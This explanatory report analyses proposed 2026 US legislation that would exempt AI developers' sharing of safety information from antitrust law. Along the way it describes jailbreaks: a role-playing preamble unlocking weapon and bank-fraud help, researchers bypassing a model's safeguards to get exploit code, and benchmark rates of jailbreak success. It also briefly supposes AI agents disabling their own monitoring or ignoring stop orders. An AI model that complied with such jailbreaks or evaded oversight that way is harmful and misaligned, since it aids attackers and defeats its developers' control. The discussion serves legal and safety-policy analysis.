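# AI safeguards against both catastrophic and ordinary harms, and the scope of an antitrust exemption for safety cooperation

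## Why AI companies seek antitrust protection for safety cooperation

An antitrust exemption is a statutory rule that specified conduct between competitors does not violate the antitrust laws. In the summer of 2026, members of both houses of the US Congress proposed one for developers of artificial intelligence (AI), so that rivals such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could warn each other about dangerous weaknesses in their models and work together on fixes. The proposals cover only catastrophic risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, the failure of critical infrastructure and the loss of control over an AI system. But much of what the companies would share also stops fraud, harassment and other everyday abuse. How far the exemption would protect safeguards that serve both purposes depends on its wording and on antitrust law that predates AI.

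### Agreements between competitors

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a federal law passed in 1890, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so it does not cover a company that decides alone to hold a model back or that posts a newly found weakness on its own website.

*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a court must choose a standard for judging an agreement between competitors. Price fixing, market allocation and other nakedly anticompetitive agreements are illegal per se, so the plaintiff only has to prove that the agreement existed, and evidence of good motives or good results does not help the defendants. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition. Usually, the plaintiff must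 first show that the agreement substantially harms competition in some market, for instance through higher prices, lower output or worse products. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendants must show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have produced the same benefit.

Safety cooperation can fall almost anywhere on this scale. Felstead's hardest case is a coordinated pause, in which companies agree to stop developing a type of model once one of them finds a dangerous capability. A court could easily see that as competitors agreeing to restrict output, which is close to the core of what the Sherman Act forbids. Joint research falls much lower on the scale. Courts commonly judge legitimate research collaborations under the rule of reason, according to *CEI Comments on Collaboration Guidelines Request for Information*, a filing by the Competitive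 Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Exchanging technical findings about a model's weaknesses looks much more like research than like a pause.

Because the penalties are large, company lawyers worry even about agreements that courts would probably uphold. A private plaintiff who proves an antitrust injury recovers treble damages, which are three times the actual loss, plus attorneys' fees. If an unlawful agreement cost a group of customers $10 million, they could recover $30 million plus fees, and could collect all of it from any one participant. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the federal law, but customers and shut-out competitors can also sue. State attorneys general can sue too, under federal law or their own states' antitrust statutes. A startup left out of a safety-sharing group could plausibly file such a case.

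Congress has softened these penalties before. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying joint ventures by the rule of reason, and companies that notify the government of a venture face actual rather than treble damages. The Act excludes agreements that restrict output. The limit on damages also doesn't cover informal exchanges, such as a phone call between two researchers about a flaw they found that morning, because there is no venture to report.

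### Why public safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court largely barred companies from defending an agreement against an antitrust lawsuit by arguing that it made the public safer. The Society's code of ethics forbade its members to bid against each other on price, so an engineer could not discuss fees until the client had chosen an engineer. When the government sued, the Society argued that price competition would tempt engineers to bid too low and then skimp on design, and that badly designed bridges and buildings kill people.

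The Court rejected the defence without deciding whether the prediction was right. It held that the rule of reason limits a judge to asking how an agreement affects competition, so a judge may not consider whether competition is good for the industry. The Court added that an industry with special reasons to limit competition should ask Congress for an exemption.

The usual argument for AI safety cooperation is that competitive pressure pushes companies to release models early and cut back on testing, so some agreement among them is necessary to protect the public. This closely resembles the engineers' argument. It may well describe the industry correctly, but using it to defend an agreement to delay releases conflicts with the 1978 decision. One of the antitrust experts polled for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) objected to any weighing of safety against lost competition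 because the decision "arguably" rules it out. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026), an article in favour of legislation, likewise concedes that public-safety justifications for such restraints "do not fare well".

The decision has less bearing on sharing safeguards than on pauses, because defendants only have to justify agreements that restrain competition. If one company tells another that a certain string of text gets past the safeguards on both their models, each still sets its own prices, picks its own release dates and decides for itself what to do about the flaw. If a plaintiff did show some harm, the companies could argue that sharing led to better products, a benefit antitrust law has always counted. Their defense would be weaker if they had also promised each other to use a common filter and nothing stricter, because that promise limits competition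 over the quality of safeguards.

### What an exemption adds to agency guidance

Much of this sharing is probably lawful already, but the companies want a statute partly so that they can share information faster. Antitrust analysis depends heavily on the facts, so a careful lawyer must review each proposed exchange separately, and the researcher who asked may give up before the answer comes. Companies can request a business review letter from the DOJ or an advisory opinion from the FTC, but these procedures often take months, according to Just Security. That is too slow when outsiders are already exploiting a flaw.

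The evidence that antitrust fears hold companies back comes mostly from the companies and from people who want the law changed. The Just Security article is by people in the second group, whose organisation, the Law Reform Institute, gave the sponsors input on the bill now before Congress. The article reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their in-house lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not cooperating more. It also cites testimony by Chris Meserole, who directs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong. Meserole testified that the members had been cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, the copying of a model by training another on its answers, and had not discussed how to counter it at all. His account is fairly specific, and he is in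 a position to know. But the article allows that commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also get in the way, and some cooperation happens regardless. OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, though only models already released to the public, a limit that Felstead tentatively attributes to fear of regulators. Antitrust law is probably a real obstacle, but nobody has measured how large it is.

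Until December 2024, companies could at least consult the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which the DOJ and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines explained how the agencies would analyse joint projects and described "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to harm competition. The agencies withdrew them, saying that they relied on outdated policy statements and no longer reflected how the law had developed. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now chair of the FTC, dissented. The agencies did not replace the guidelines, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) complained in its comments to them.

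Those comments responded to a joint public inquiry that the agencies opened in February 2026 into possible new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The think tank asked for a safe harbour for AI safety and security work. RAND, the Council on Strategic Risks and several others also urged the agencies to give guidance on such work. By early August the agencies had not published any guidance on AI security.

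New guidance would help, and the agencies could issue it without Congress. But it would describe only how two federal agencies intend to use their own powers, so private plaintiffs and state attorneys general could still sue a company that relied on it. An exemption would give the company a defence in court against private plaintiffs as well as the agencies. The 2026 proposals borrow a definition of "antitrust laws" that also includes state antitrust law to the extent that it is consistent with federal law.

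The definition comes from the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, whose history is the closest precedent for the present proposals. In 2014 the DOJ and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyber threats because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust. The agencies said jointly that antitrust should not be an obstacle to legitimate sharing. Enough doubt remained that Congress passed the Act the following year, exempting the exchange of certain cybersecurity information and related assistance from antitrust law. The Just Security article concedes that the Act may have changed little about what companies could lawfully do, and that its main effect was to make them sure that such sharing was legal.

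Courts would judge conduct outside an exemption under ordinary antitrust law, asking whether there was an agreement and whether it harmed competition more than it helped. Falling outside the exemption would not itself make the conduct illegal. Even supporters of legislation presume that existing law permits some sharing of information about AI security risks, and an exchange confined to technical facts, with nothing about prices, customers or release plans, would probably be lawful in most cases. But the company would lack the assurance an exemption provides, which may be most of what matters to a lawyer deciding whether an email can go out that afternoon.

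### Catastrophic harm, ordinary harm and safeguards against both

Catastrophic harm means the kinds of large-scale harm that the proposals list. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, a July 2026 bill, has the fullest list. It covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and offensive cyber weapons; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; AI systems that people can no longer properly oversee or shut down; and AI that improves itself in ways that risk one of those outcomes. It also covers the theft or use of AI by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran in ways that threaten national security, and certain weaknesses that would let outsiders into a system.

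Ordinary harm is misuse outside those lists, such as fraud, harassment, sexual exploitation or self-harm advice. "Ordinary" is a legal category here, and harms in it can still be severe. Self-harm advice can lead to a death, and a well-run scam can take the savings of thousands of people.

The cooperation at issue involves four main safeguards:

- A jailbreak report describes an input or strategy that gets a model to give answers its developer meant to block.
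- A refusal classifier is a separate model, or a small probe attached to the main one, that reads prompts and answers and blocks those it scores as harmful.
- Misuse detection finds abusive accounts or campaigns from patterns of use, usually across many conversations.
- Red-teaming is the testing of a model by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.

A dual-purpose safeguard is a piece of information, a tool or a practice that reduces both catastrophic and ordinary harms.

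Suppose a researcher at one company discovers that placing a certain role-playing preamble in front of almost any request makes the company's model comply. With the preamble, the model gives advice on producing a biological weapon and writes a phone script for someone posing as a bank's fraud department. The researcher suspects that a competitor's model has the same flaw and wants to send the competitor the preamble and both results. Only the weapon advice concerns a risk on the list. But both tests used the same preamble, so a competitor that blocks it will probably prevent both kinds of misuse.

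Under the July 2026 bill, addressing the listed risks would have to be the "exclusive purpose" of the exchange, with no more than an insubstantial part of it serving any other purpose. A court might find the whole email protected, or only the half about the weapon, or none of it. Even if none of it were protected, the email would probably be lawful, but the company's lawyer would still have to do the case-by-case analysis that the exemption was supposed to make unnecessary.

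### The proposals in Congress

Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, offered an early version of the exemption on 18 June 2026, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). On 13 July Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, filed a very similar text as an amendment to S. 4784, the Senate's defence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2027. The Congressional Record (2026) lists it as "ordered to lie on the table", which here means that the Senate had not voted on it.

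Ten days later, on 23 July, Schiff and Banks introduced the July 2026 bill in the Senate as stand-alone legislation, and Latta and George Whitesides, a California Democrat, introduced it in the House. The sponsors argued that day that the law already lets companies share information about cyber threats, but that no comparable law covers risks specific to AI (Office of Sen. Jim Banks, 2026). Both versions went to the judiciary committees, and PolicySoup's tracking pages, *S. 5105* (2026) and *H.R. 9914* (2026), list them at the committee stage.

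The defence bill looked like the faster route because Congress passes one every year. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that senators had secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the bill earlier in the year. The word "sought" in the headline of this 17 September article suggests that the provision did not stay in the bill. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). These sources do not establish whether the final law will include an exemption.

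The politics had become harder by then. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that separate Senate talks on a bipartisan AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September. Ferguson, who had wanted to keep the old guidelines, publicly doubted the sincerity of AI companies that ask for both more safety regulation and antitrust exemptions, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The Trump administration dismissed the companies' request for a broad exemption as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep competitors out.

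As late as 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was asking antitrust experts whether an exemption was necessary. Most of those who answered opposed one and would have welcomed agency guidance instead. But the Chamber had asked about companies agreeing to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which is much riskier than exchanging jailbreak reports. An expert could oppose an exemption for such agreements and still support a narrow one for sharing safeguards.

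## How the July 2026 bill confines its exemption to catastrophic risks

The July 2026 bill would protect cooperation between competitors only if it concerns one of six listed risks and its exclusive purpose is to address such a risk. A company that shares a dual-purpose safeguard would have to show that the safeguard relates to a listed risk and that stopping fraud or harassment was at most an insubstantial part of what the company was doing. Congress has not passed the bill, so no court has interpreted it, and several key phrases can plausibly be read in more than one way.

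### The six covered risks

The bill defines a "covered artificial intelligence security risk" as the potential for AI to do or undergo certain things, which the U.S. Senate text letters (A) to (F):

- (A) A "covered nation" steals, distils, weaponises, trains, develops or deploys the AI in a way that poses a significant threat to national security. The covered nations are China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and the entry extends to entities that they own, control or direct.
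- (B) The AI gives substantial help to someone developing or deploying a weapon, whether chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or a tool for offensive cyberattacks.
- (C) The AI disrupts or degrades critical infrastructure, or makes its operators lose control of it, and this is reasonably likely to have a significant impact on security or on national public health or safety.
- (D) The AI substantially reduces the ability of developers, users, auditors, government bodies or others with authority over it to oversee it, control it, restrict access to it or shut it down.
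- (E) The AI autonomously improves AI capabilities, or substantially helps to, in a way that creates a substantial risk of (A) to (D).
- (F) The AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of (A) to (E), or that happens for the benefit of a covered nation or under its direction or control.

This list has no catch-all for similar dangers, and the bill gives no agency the power to add to it. But the wording of the entries is fairly broad. A covered risk is only a "potential", so companies could cooperate before an incident occurred. The weapons entry also sets no minimum number of victims, so help with a nerve agent that could kill only three people would count.

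Entry (A) comes first because the sponsors promote the bill mainly as a response to foreign copying of American models. Their one-page summary, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (Senator Adam Schiff's office, 2026), opens with distillation and reports that Anthropic caught Chinese labs using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. The summary does not mention jailbreaks. The bill may well cover many of them, but only through general wording that the sponsors mostly explain with other examples.

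### Exchanging information and agreeing to delays

Cooperation must serve a "covered artificial intelligence security purpose", which means protecting against, identifying, evaluating, testing, analysing, preventing, investigating or mitigating a covered risk. This list covers nearly all the safety work a company might do on such a risk.

The bill would protect two kinds of conduct. In the simpler kind, two or more "non-Federal entities" exchange information or assistance related to a covered risk. Assistance includes software, hardware, data and personnel, so a company could give a competitor a refusal classifier or test prompts, or lend it an engineer. The companies would not have to tell the government beforehand. As Just Security points out, both small developers and members of the Frontier Model Forum could use the exemption.

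The bill would also protect agreements to delay or otherwise limit the release, deployment, use, development, training, testing or evaluation of AI. Just Security gives the example of companies that want to let the government examine new models for longer than 30 days before release, but fear losing ground if they wait alone. Before such a delay begins, the companies must send written notice to the Assistant Attorney General who heads the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, describing the specific covered risk and the scope of the restriction. They do not need a reply, so under the bill's wording the delay could start the same day. The notice would stay secret, and the department could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction.

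The bill requires companies to notify the department only of an agreement to delay or limit AI, so a researcher could send a jailbreak report to a competitor without notice. The sponsors' summary from Schiff's office is misleading because it says companies must notify the department "before any coordinated action".

Some safeguard agreements are hard to assign to one of the two kinds of conduct. A company that gives another its classifier is providing assistance. If both then promise to run the classifier on every conversation, the promise goes beyond an exchange and arguably limits the "use" of AI, because the classifier blocks some requests. A cautious lawyer would send the notice, but it must name a specific covered risk, which is difficult if the companies want the classifier to catch scams as well as weapons requests.

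The bill borrows some of its definitions from the 2015 cybersecurity law. A stopgap measure keeps that law's protections in force only until 11 December, according to *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

### Who must prove what

The exemption would be an affirmative defence, so a company accused of breaking antitrust law would have to raise it. The company would then have to prove by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that it acted in good faith and exclusively for the purpose the bill requires.

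The exemption therefore protects companies less than the word "immunity" suggests. A competitor or customer could still sue, and the company might have to hand over its internal messages before a judge ruled on the defence. Those messages would matter a great deal for dual-purpose work. If an engineer had written "this will also kill most of our refund scams", the plaintiff would quote it. A company that wanted to rely on the exemption would have good reason to keep a narrow record of why it shared each item.

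A company that failed to prove the defence would not automatically lose, because the plaintiff would still have to show a violation of ordinary antitrust law. The sponsors' summary is unclear on this point because it states that companies "are liable" for any coordination on actions outside the covered risks. The bill only preserves private lawsuits over antitrust violations that the exemption does not cover, and does not itself make such coordination illegal.

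To keep information sharing from becoming a cover for ordinary collusion, the bill excludes price-fixing, dividing up markets, monopolisation, boycotts and exchanges of price or cost information. These exclusions apply only to exchanges of information or assistance, not to agreed delays, probably because a delay restricts output and a court might otherwise treat the exclusions as cancelling the protection. The boycott exclusion could affect the sharing of misuse signals. If several companies circulate the details of an abusive account and then all refuse to serve its owner, the owner may call that a boycott.

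The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, against conduct that violates the antitrust laws. The exemption would not block the injunction if the companies had failed to prove their defence, or if the Attorney General demonstrated that their actions were reasonably likely to increase covered risks overall, even if the companies were sincere. Only covered risks count in that calculation. Suppose companies agree to hold back a model that could help design pathogens but that banks also want for detecting fraud. If the delay lowers the weapons risk but exposes more people to scams, the extra scams are not a reason for an injunction under this provision.

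### How much of an exchange may serve other purposes

The bill defines "exclusive purpose" to allow "not more than an insubstantial part of the relevant action" to serve other purposes. The phrase resembles the tax rules for charities, and the bill attaches no percentage to it. The drafters also changed what a court should measure. The Latta amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives, the Schiff-Banks amendment in the Congressional Record and the July 2026 bill appeared within five weeks of one another, and each has a different test.

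| | Latta amendment, 18 June | Senate amendment, 13 July | July 2026 bill, 23 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may serve other purposes only in insubstantial part | "the use of the information or assistance" | "the information or assistance" | "the relevant action" |
| Who receives notice of a delay | Attorney General and Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Attorney General | Assistant Attorney General for antitrust |
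| Infrastructure risk mentions "national economic security" | Yes | Yes | No |

The difference between the tests could decide real cases. Suppose Company A finds a jailbreak while testing whether its model will help with biological weapons. It sends Company B only the jailbreak and the weapons results. B blocks the jailbreak in all its products, and over the next month the block stops 50 requests about pathogens and 20,000 requests for scam scripts.

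Under the Latta amendment, a plaintiff could argue that the exchange fails because nearly all the use of A's report served another purpose. Counting blocked requests is a crude way to measure use, and B could reply that it installed the block because of pathogens and that stopping the scams was a side effect. But B would have to win that argument in court. Under the July 2026 bill, the relevant action is probably A sending the report, which it did because of the weapons results, so the exchange would pass.

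The opposite can also happen. Suppose A sends B a file of 100 test prompts, 10 about nerve agents and 90 about harassment and fraud. B's weapons team runs the 10 nerve-agent prompts and deletes the rest. The exchange qualifies for the exemption under the Latta amendment, because B used the file only for a covered purpose. It probably doesn't qualify under the July 2026 bill, because most of what A sent had nothing to do with a covered risk. The Senate amendment of 13 July would give the same results as the July 2026 bill in both examples, because a court would look at the content of what A sent.

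The July 2026 test is clearly better for the sender. Under the Latta amendment, A's protection depended on what B did later, which A could not control or easily find out. Under the newer test, A's lawyer can read the email and decide whether it is protected before A sends it.

But the lawyer would need to know what counts as one action, which the bill does not define. If the action is the earlier email about the role-playing preamble that unlocks both weapon advice and a bank-fraud script, half its results concern fraud, and a court could easily call half substantial. If the action is a year-long programme of weapons testing in which the researcher sent 500 such emails, the fraud result is a tiny part of it. The companies would argue that the action is the programme, and the plaintiff would argue that it is the email. The text supports either reading, though the singular "the relevant action"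 perhaps fits the email slightly better.

### What recipients may do with the information

A recipient of information or assistance must also use what it receives for a covered purpose and have reasonable internal controls "to limit the extent to which" it can use the material for other purposes. The wording of these conditions did not change between June and July.

The clause seems to restrict other uses without forbidding them, since to "limit the extent" of something implies that some of it may remain. The drafters described the purpose of an exchange as "exclusive" but did not say that recipients must use the information "only" or "exclusively" for a covered purpose. So if a company received a jailbreak report about weapons, fixed the weapons problem and let its fraud team learn something from the report, it would not seem to break the clause, provided it had some control over who could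 use the report and for what.

A serious counterargument is that any company claiming the exemption must prove that its own "actions" had the exclusive purpose. If a recipient's actions include everything it later does with the report, the strict test also applies to those later uses, and passing the report to the fraud team would risk losing the exemption. If its only action is receiving the report, the looser clause governs what follows. The looser reading gives that clause more effect. On the strict reading, recipients could never make more than insubstantial use of the information for other purposes, so a separate duty to limit such use would add little beyond the need for controls.

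Under the Latta amendment's definition of exclusive purpose, a recipient that used the information heavily against fraud would fail the main test regardless of its internal controls. The July 2026 bill moved the test from use to action, which arguably gave recipients more room. Nothing in the sponsors' published summaries suggests that they intended this.

The clause works best for material that a company can restrict access to. For example, a company can limit a file of test prompts to its biosecurity team, record who opens it, and forbid its use in training a commercial product. The drafters probably had this kind of commercial use in mind, since a competitor's test results could reveal a good deal about its models. A fix is much harder to confine. Once B's filter recognises the role-playing preamble, it blocks the preamble for everyone, including people who want phone scripts for a scam.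 B could comply literally by switching the filter off for requests about fraud, but a court is unlikely to consider that a *reasonable* control.

A recipient that broke the conditions would lose its own protection, but the sender would keep its defence, which makes it easier for companies to send reports. But in a regular two-way exchange, every company is both sender and recipient, so a plaintiff who proved an antitrust violation could collect the full treble damages from whichever participant had the weakest controls.

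### Whether a general jailbreak is a covered risk

A jailbreak that works only for questions about nerve agents fits the weapons entry. General jailbreaks, which work for almost any request, are harder to fit under an entry but more useful to share. Companies could share them more easily if the bill treated the weakness itself as a covered risk, regardless of what the jailbreak produced. The best arguments for reading the bill that way come from entries (D) and (F).

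Entry (D) covers AI that substantially reduces its developer's ability to "control" or "restrict access to" it, including through malicious activity involving the AI. It does not require a weapon, a death or any other particular harm. A company could argue that a model that ignores its developer's rules when someone adds a role-playing preamble is, to that extent, out of the developer's control.

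The entry does not clearly cover a typical jailbreak. It concerns the AI's potential to reduce someone's control, but in a typical jailbreak a human user directs the model, which merely complies. The mention of malicious activity weakens this objection, since the activity could be the user's. But the developer of a jailbroken chatbot can still read the conversation, ban the account, patch the filter or take the model offline. It has lost control over some answers, which is hard to describe as a substantial loss of its ability to oversee or shut down the system. The entry fits better where a jailbreak makes an AI agent disable its own monitoring, or where the agent keeps working after its operator has told it to stop.

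Entry (F) is more promising because its definition of "unauthorized access" includes unauthorised *use*. Someone with a valid account who tricks the model into breaking the developer's rules is plausibly using it without authorisation. The definition also includes any "compromise affecting the integrity, reliability, or security" of the AI, which arguably covers a general jailbreak.

A jailbreak that allows unauthorised use is a covered risk only if that use also creates a substantial risk of one of the consequences in (A) to (E), or involves a covered nation. Whether it creates such a risk depends on what the model can do. If the model can provide expert information about pathogens, the preamble creates a substantial risk of helping someone build a weapon, so the vulnerability is a covered risk even if everyone who has exploited it so far wanted scam scripts. The same preamble creates no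 such risk on a small customer-service model that can't provide useful information about weapons. The exemption could therefore clearly cover a researcher who reports the flaw in one company's model, while it is unclear whether it covers the same researcher reporting it in another's.

Under the second possibility, unauthorised use that benefits a covered nation counts no matter how small the harm. If a group working for the North Korean government jailbreaks a model to write scam messages, the vulnerability is a covered risk even though the harm is ordinary fraud. The vulnerability would not be covered if a criminal gang in Ohio did the same thing. A developer that wants to send a warning will often be unable to tell which kind of group is responsible.

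A court would probably want some evidence that a covered nation was involved, or at least a specific reason to expect it, before applying this part of entry (F). Read literally, the provision could cover nearly every jailbreak, because a covered risk is only a potential, and any weakness in a popular model could attract a hostile government. But under that reading, the separate requirement of a substantial risk of (A) to (E) would almost never matter, and courts try to avoid readings that leave part of a statute without effect. The sponsors' descriptions also support a narrower reading. The Office of Sen. Jim Banks calls the exemption a "narrowly tailored" safe harbour for "defined national security risks", and Representative George Whitesides's office likewise describes a bill about distillation by foreign adversaries and other national security risks.

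Entry (F) is best read as covering general jailbreaks of models powerful enough to help with a listed catastrophe. These are probably the jailbreaks that leading developers most want to share. A report on such a jailbreak would relate to a covered risk, but the company must still prove that it sent the report solely to address that risk, which would be difficult if the report were full of examples about fraud.

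### What the list leaves out

The list omits most of what a trust-and-safety team handles in a normal week, including fraud, harassment, stalking, blackmail, the sexual exploitation of children, fake intimate images and advice on suicide. Cooperation against these harms could qualify for the exemption only if it were connected to a listed risk, such as a covered nation's unauthorised use of the model.

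The weapons entry also does not mention guns or conventional explosives, so it probably does not cover a jailbreak that produces instructions for a pipe bomb, even though the bomb could kill more people than a small amount of poison. It probably does not cover a model that helps someone plan a mass shooting either.

Other cases are uncertain because the bill does not define terms such as "offensive cyber weapon". Malware that destroys a hospital's records would surely qualify, and a convincing phishing email probably would not. A program that steals banking passwords is somewhere in between, and companies fighting online fraud see many such programs.

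The infrastructure entry became somewhat less useful against financial crime between June and July. The Latta amendment in June covered disruptions likely to have a significant impact on "national economic security". The July 2026 bill dropped that phrase, leaving "security" and national public health or safety. An AI-driven wave of fraud that forced banks to suspend payments might have qualified easily under the amendment. A company could still argue that "security" includes economic security, but a plaintiff would point out that Congress removed the clearer phrase from an earlier draft.

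### How numerical definitions would compare

Some laws define catastrophe partly by the scale of the harm. In California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), the definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The definition is in section 22757.11 of the Business and Professions Code, which Counsel Stack reproduces.

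Besides meeting the numerical thresholds, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user, according to a summary by the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The summary also lists exclusions, including risks from information that was already publicly accessible in substantially similar form. A parallel definition in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* has the same numerical thresholds.

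SB 53 imposes duties on developers, such as reporting critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovery, and does not create an antitrust exemption. But its definition shows which of the same safeguards a numerical test would cover. The nerve agent that could kill three people in a room is on the federal bill's list but falls far below California's threshold. An AI agent that stole more than $1 billion in one unsupervised attack could meet California's definition, but the federal bill would cover the theft only if it also involved something on the list, such as a cyber weapon or serious damage to infrastructure.

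Everyday fraud would usually fail both tests. Suppose scammers use a jailbroken model to write phone scripts and take $60,000 from each of 20,000 victims, for a total of $1.2 billion. A court might not regard losses from thousands of separate calls as a single incident, and humans direct the scheme throughout. A large loss is not enough, because California also restricts the kinds of conduct that count.

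A numerical threshold would make an antitrust exemption harder to use. A researcher can usually tell whether a jailbreak produces advice about a biological weapon, but it is much harder to estimate, soon after discovering it, whether that advice could contribute to more than 50 deaths. The number is also somewhat arbitrary. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California Assembly committee analysis, and legislators later halved it. The July 2026 bill's list of named dangers is easier to apply for companies that need to decide quickly whether to send a warning, although it excludes some very large harms because of their type.

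## Jailbreak reports and red-teaming results

The July 2026 bill would probably protect a report of a jailbreak that unlocks weapons advice, even if the same jailbreak also helps scammers, as long as the scam material is a small part of the report or helps the recipient fix the weapons problem. The bill would probably not protect a joint test that covers a dozen kinds of harm. This matters because one jailbreak can work for many kinds of harm, and companies find that out by testing for several kinds at once.

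### What a jailbreak report contains

The recipient of a jailbreak report needs enough detail to reproduce the problem and decide how urgent it is. A useful report generally covers the affected models and versions, the conditions under which the jailbreak worked, the kinds of harm the sender tested, the severity of the results and any fix the sender has tried.

The conditions include how the sender counted successes. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, a researcher who counts individual answers will report a success rate of 10%. Another who tries each request ten times, and counts it as a success if any attempt works, will report about 65%, assuming the attempts are independent. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends stating the counting method. It also warns that a definition of success that suits one harm may not suit another. Help with a weapon may have to be correct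 and detailed enough to act on before it counts, whereas an abusive message can do harm as soon as the model writes it. The recipient therefore learns very little from a single success rate that combines weapons and harassment.

The severity of a jailbreak is hard to judge from one model alone, as an incident in June 2026 showed. Amazon researchers bypassed the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code to exploit one of them. After the US government learned of the researchers' report, it put export controls on Fable 5 and a sister model, and Anthropic suspended both for all users. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same exploit code. Anthropic classed the jailbreak as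 minor. It also trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Anthropic had an interest in calling the jailbreak minor, though outsiders with access to the other models could check the comparison.

The exemption would probably cover a report that turns out to be a false alarm. The bill's list of permitted purposes includes "evaluating" and "investigating" a covered risk, and those words would have little effect if the protection disappeared whenever an investigation found nothing serious. The sender would still need to show that it had a covered risk in mind.

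Confidentiality terms, as well as antitrust law, can stop these reports from circulating. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, complain that companies' bounty programmes for outside researchers usually impose broad confidentiality terms. A researcher who reports a jailbreak to one company may not be free to warn another whose model has the same flaw. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks is an exception that lets researchers tell other affected companies. An antitrust exemption would not remove the restrictions in the other programmes' contracts.

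### Two meanings of "universal"

Researchers call the most worrying jailbreaks "universal", but they use the word in two ways. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) define a universal jailbreak as one that reliably gets detailed harmful answers to the vast majority of questions *in a specific domain*. Their red-teamers had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. This definition suits the threat they had in mind, because a novice who wants to make a weapon needs correct help with nearly every step but doesn't need the model to help with other harms, such as writing scam scripts.

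The other meaning of "universal" is that an attack works across different kinds of harm. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government's AI Security Institute published in December 2025, uses the word for attacks that work across a range of malicious requests. In an online summary, the institute describes them as techniques that override safeguards across a range of harmful request *categories*.

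A severity scale can understate a jailbreak's breadth if it covers only one kind of harm. In July 2026, Anthropic published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores a jailbreak on how much capability an attacker gains, how many offensive tasks the jailbreak works for, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily someone can find it. The second score measures breadth only within hacking, and Anthropic treats fraud and scams that don't involve malware as outside the scope of its cyber classifiers. A jailbreak that unlocked one hacking task and a hundred kinds of these scams would therefore presumably get a low score for breadth.

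A lawyer applying the bill would give different advice depending on what "universal" means in the report. If it means the jailbreak works on nearly all questions about biological weapons, the report concerns a covered risk and need not mention fraud. If it means the jailbreak works for weapons, scams and harassment, the report is dual-purpose, and the lawyer has to ask how much of it concerns each.

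### Whether a flaw carries over to other harms

A jailbreak often changes how a user presents a request and leaves the harmful goal the same, so a method found with one kind of request may well work with another. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested this on eight open-weight models, which anyone can download. MLCommons is a consortium that runs AI benchmarks, and its AILuminate safety benchmark sorts harms into twelve categories. The jailbreak benchmark used eleven of them, leaving out specialised advice, with 24 prompts in each. The researchers first sent each prompt in its plain form and then with known jailbreaks applied. These are some of the results, averaged across the models:

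| Harm category | Unsafe answers to plain prompts | Unsafe answers to jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% |
| Non-violent crimes | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| All eleven categories | 11.08% | 18.65% |

With plain prompts, the models were almost five times as likely to give an unsafe answer about hate as about weapons. The jailbreaks removed most of that difference. This suggests that these models' protection against weapons requests relies heavily on the same general refusal training as their protection against other harmful requests.

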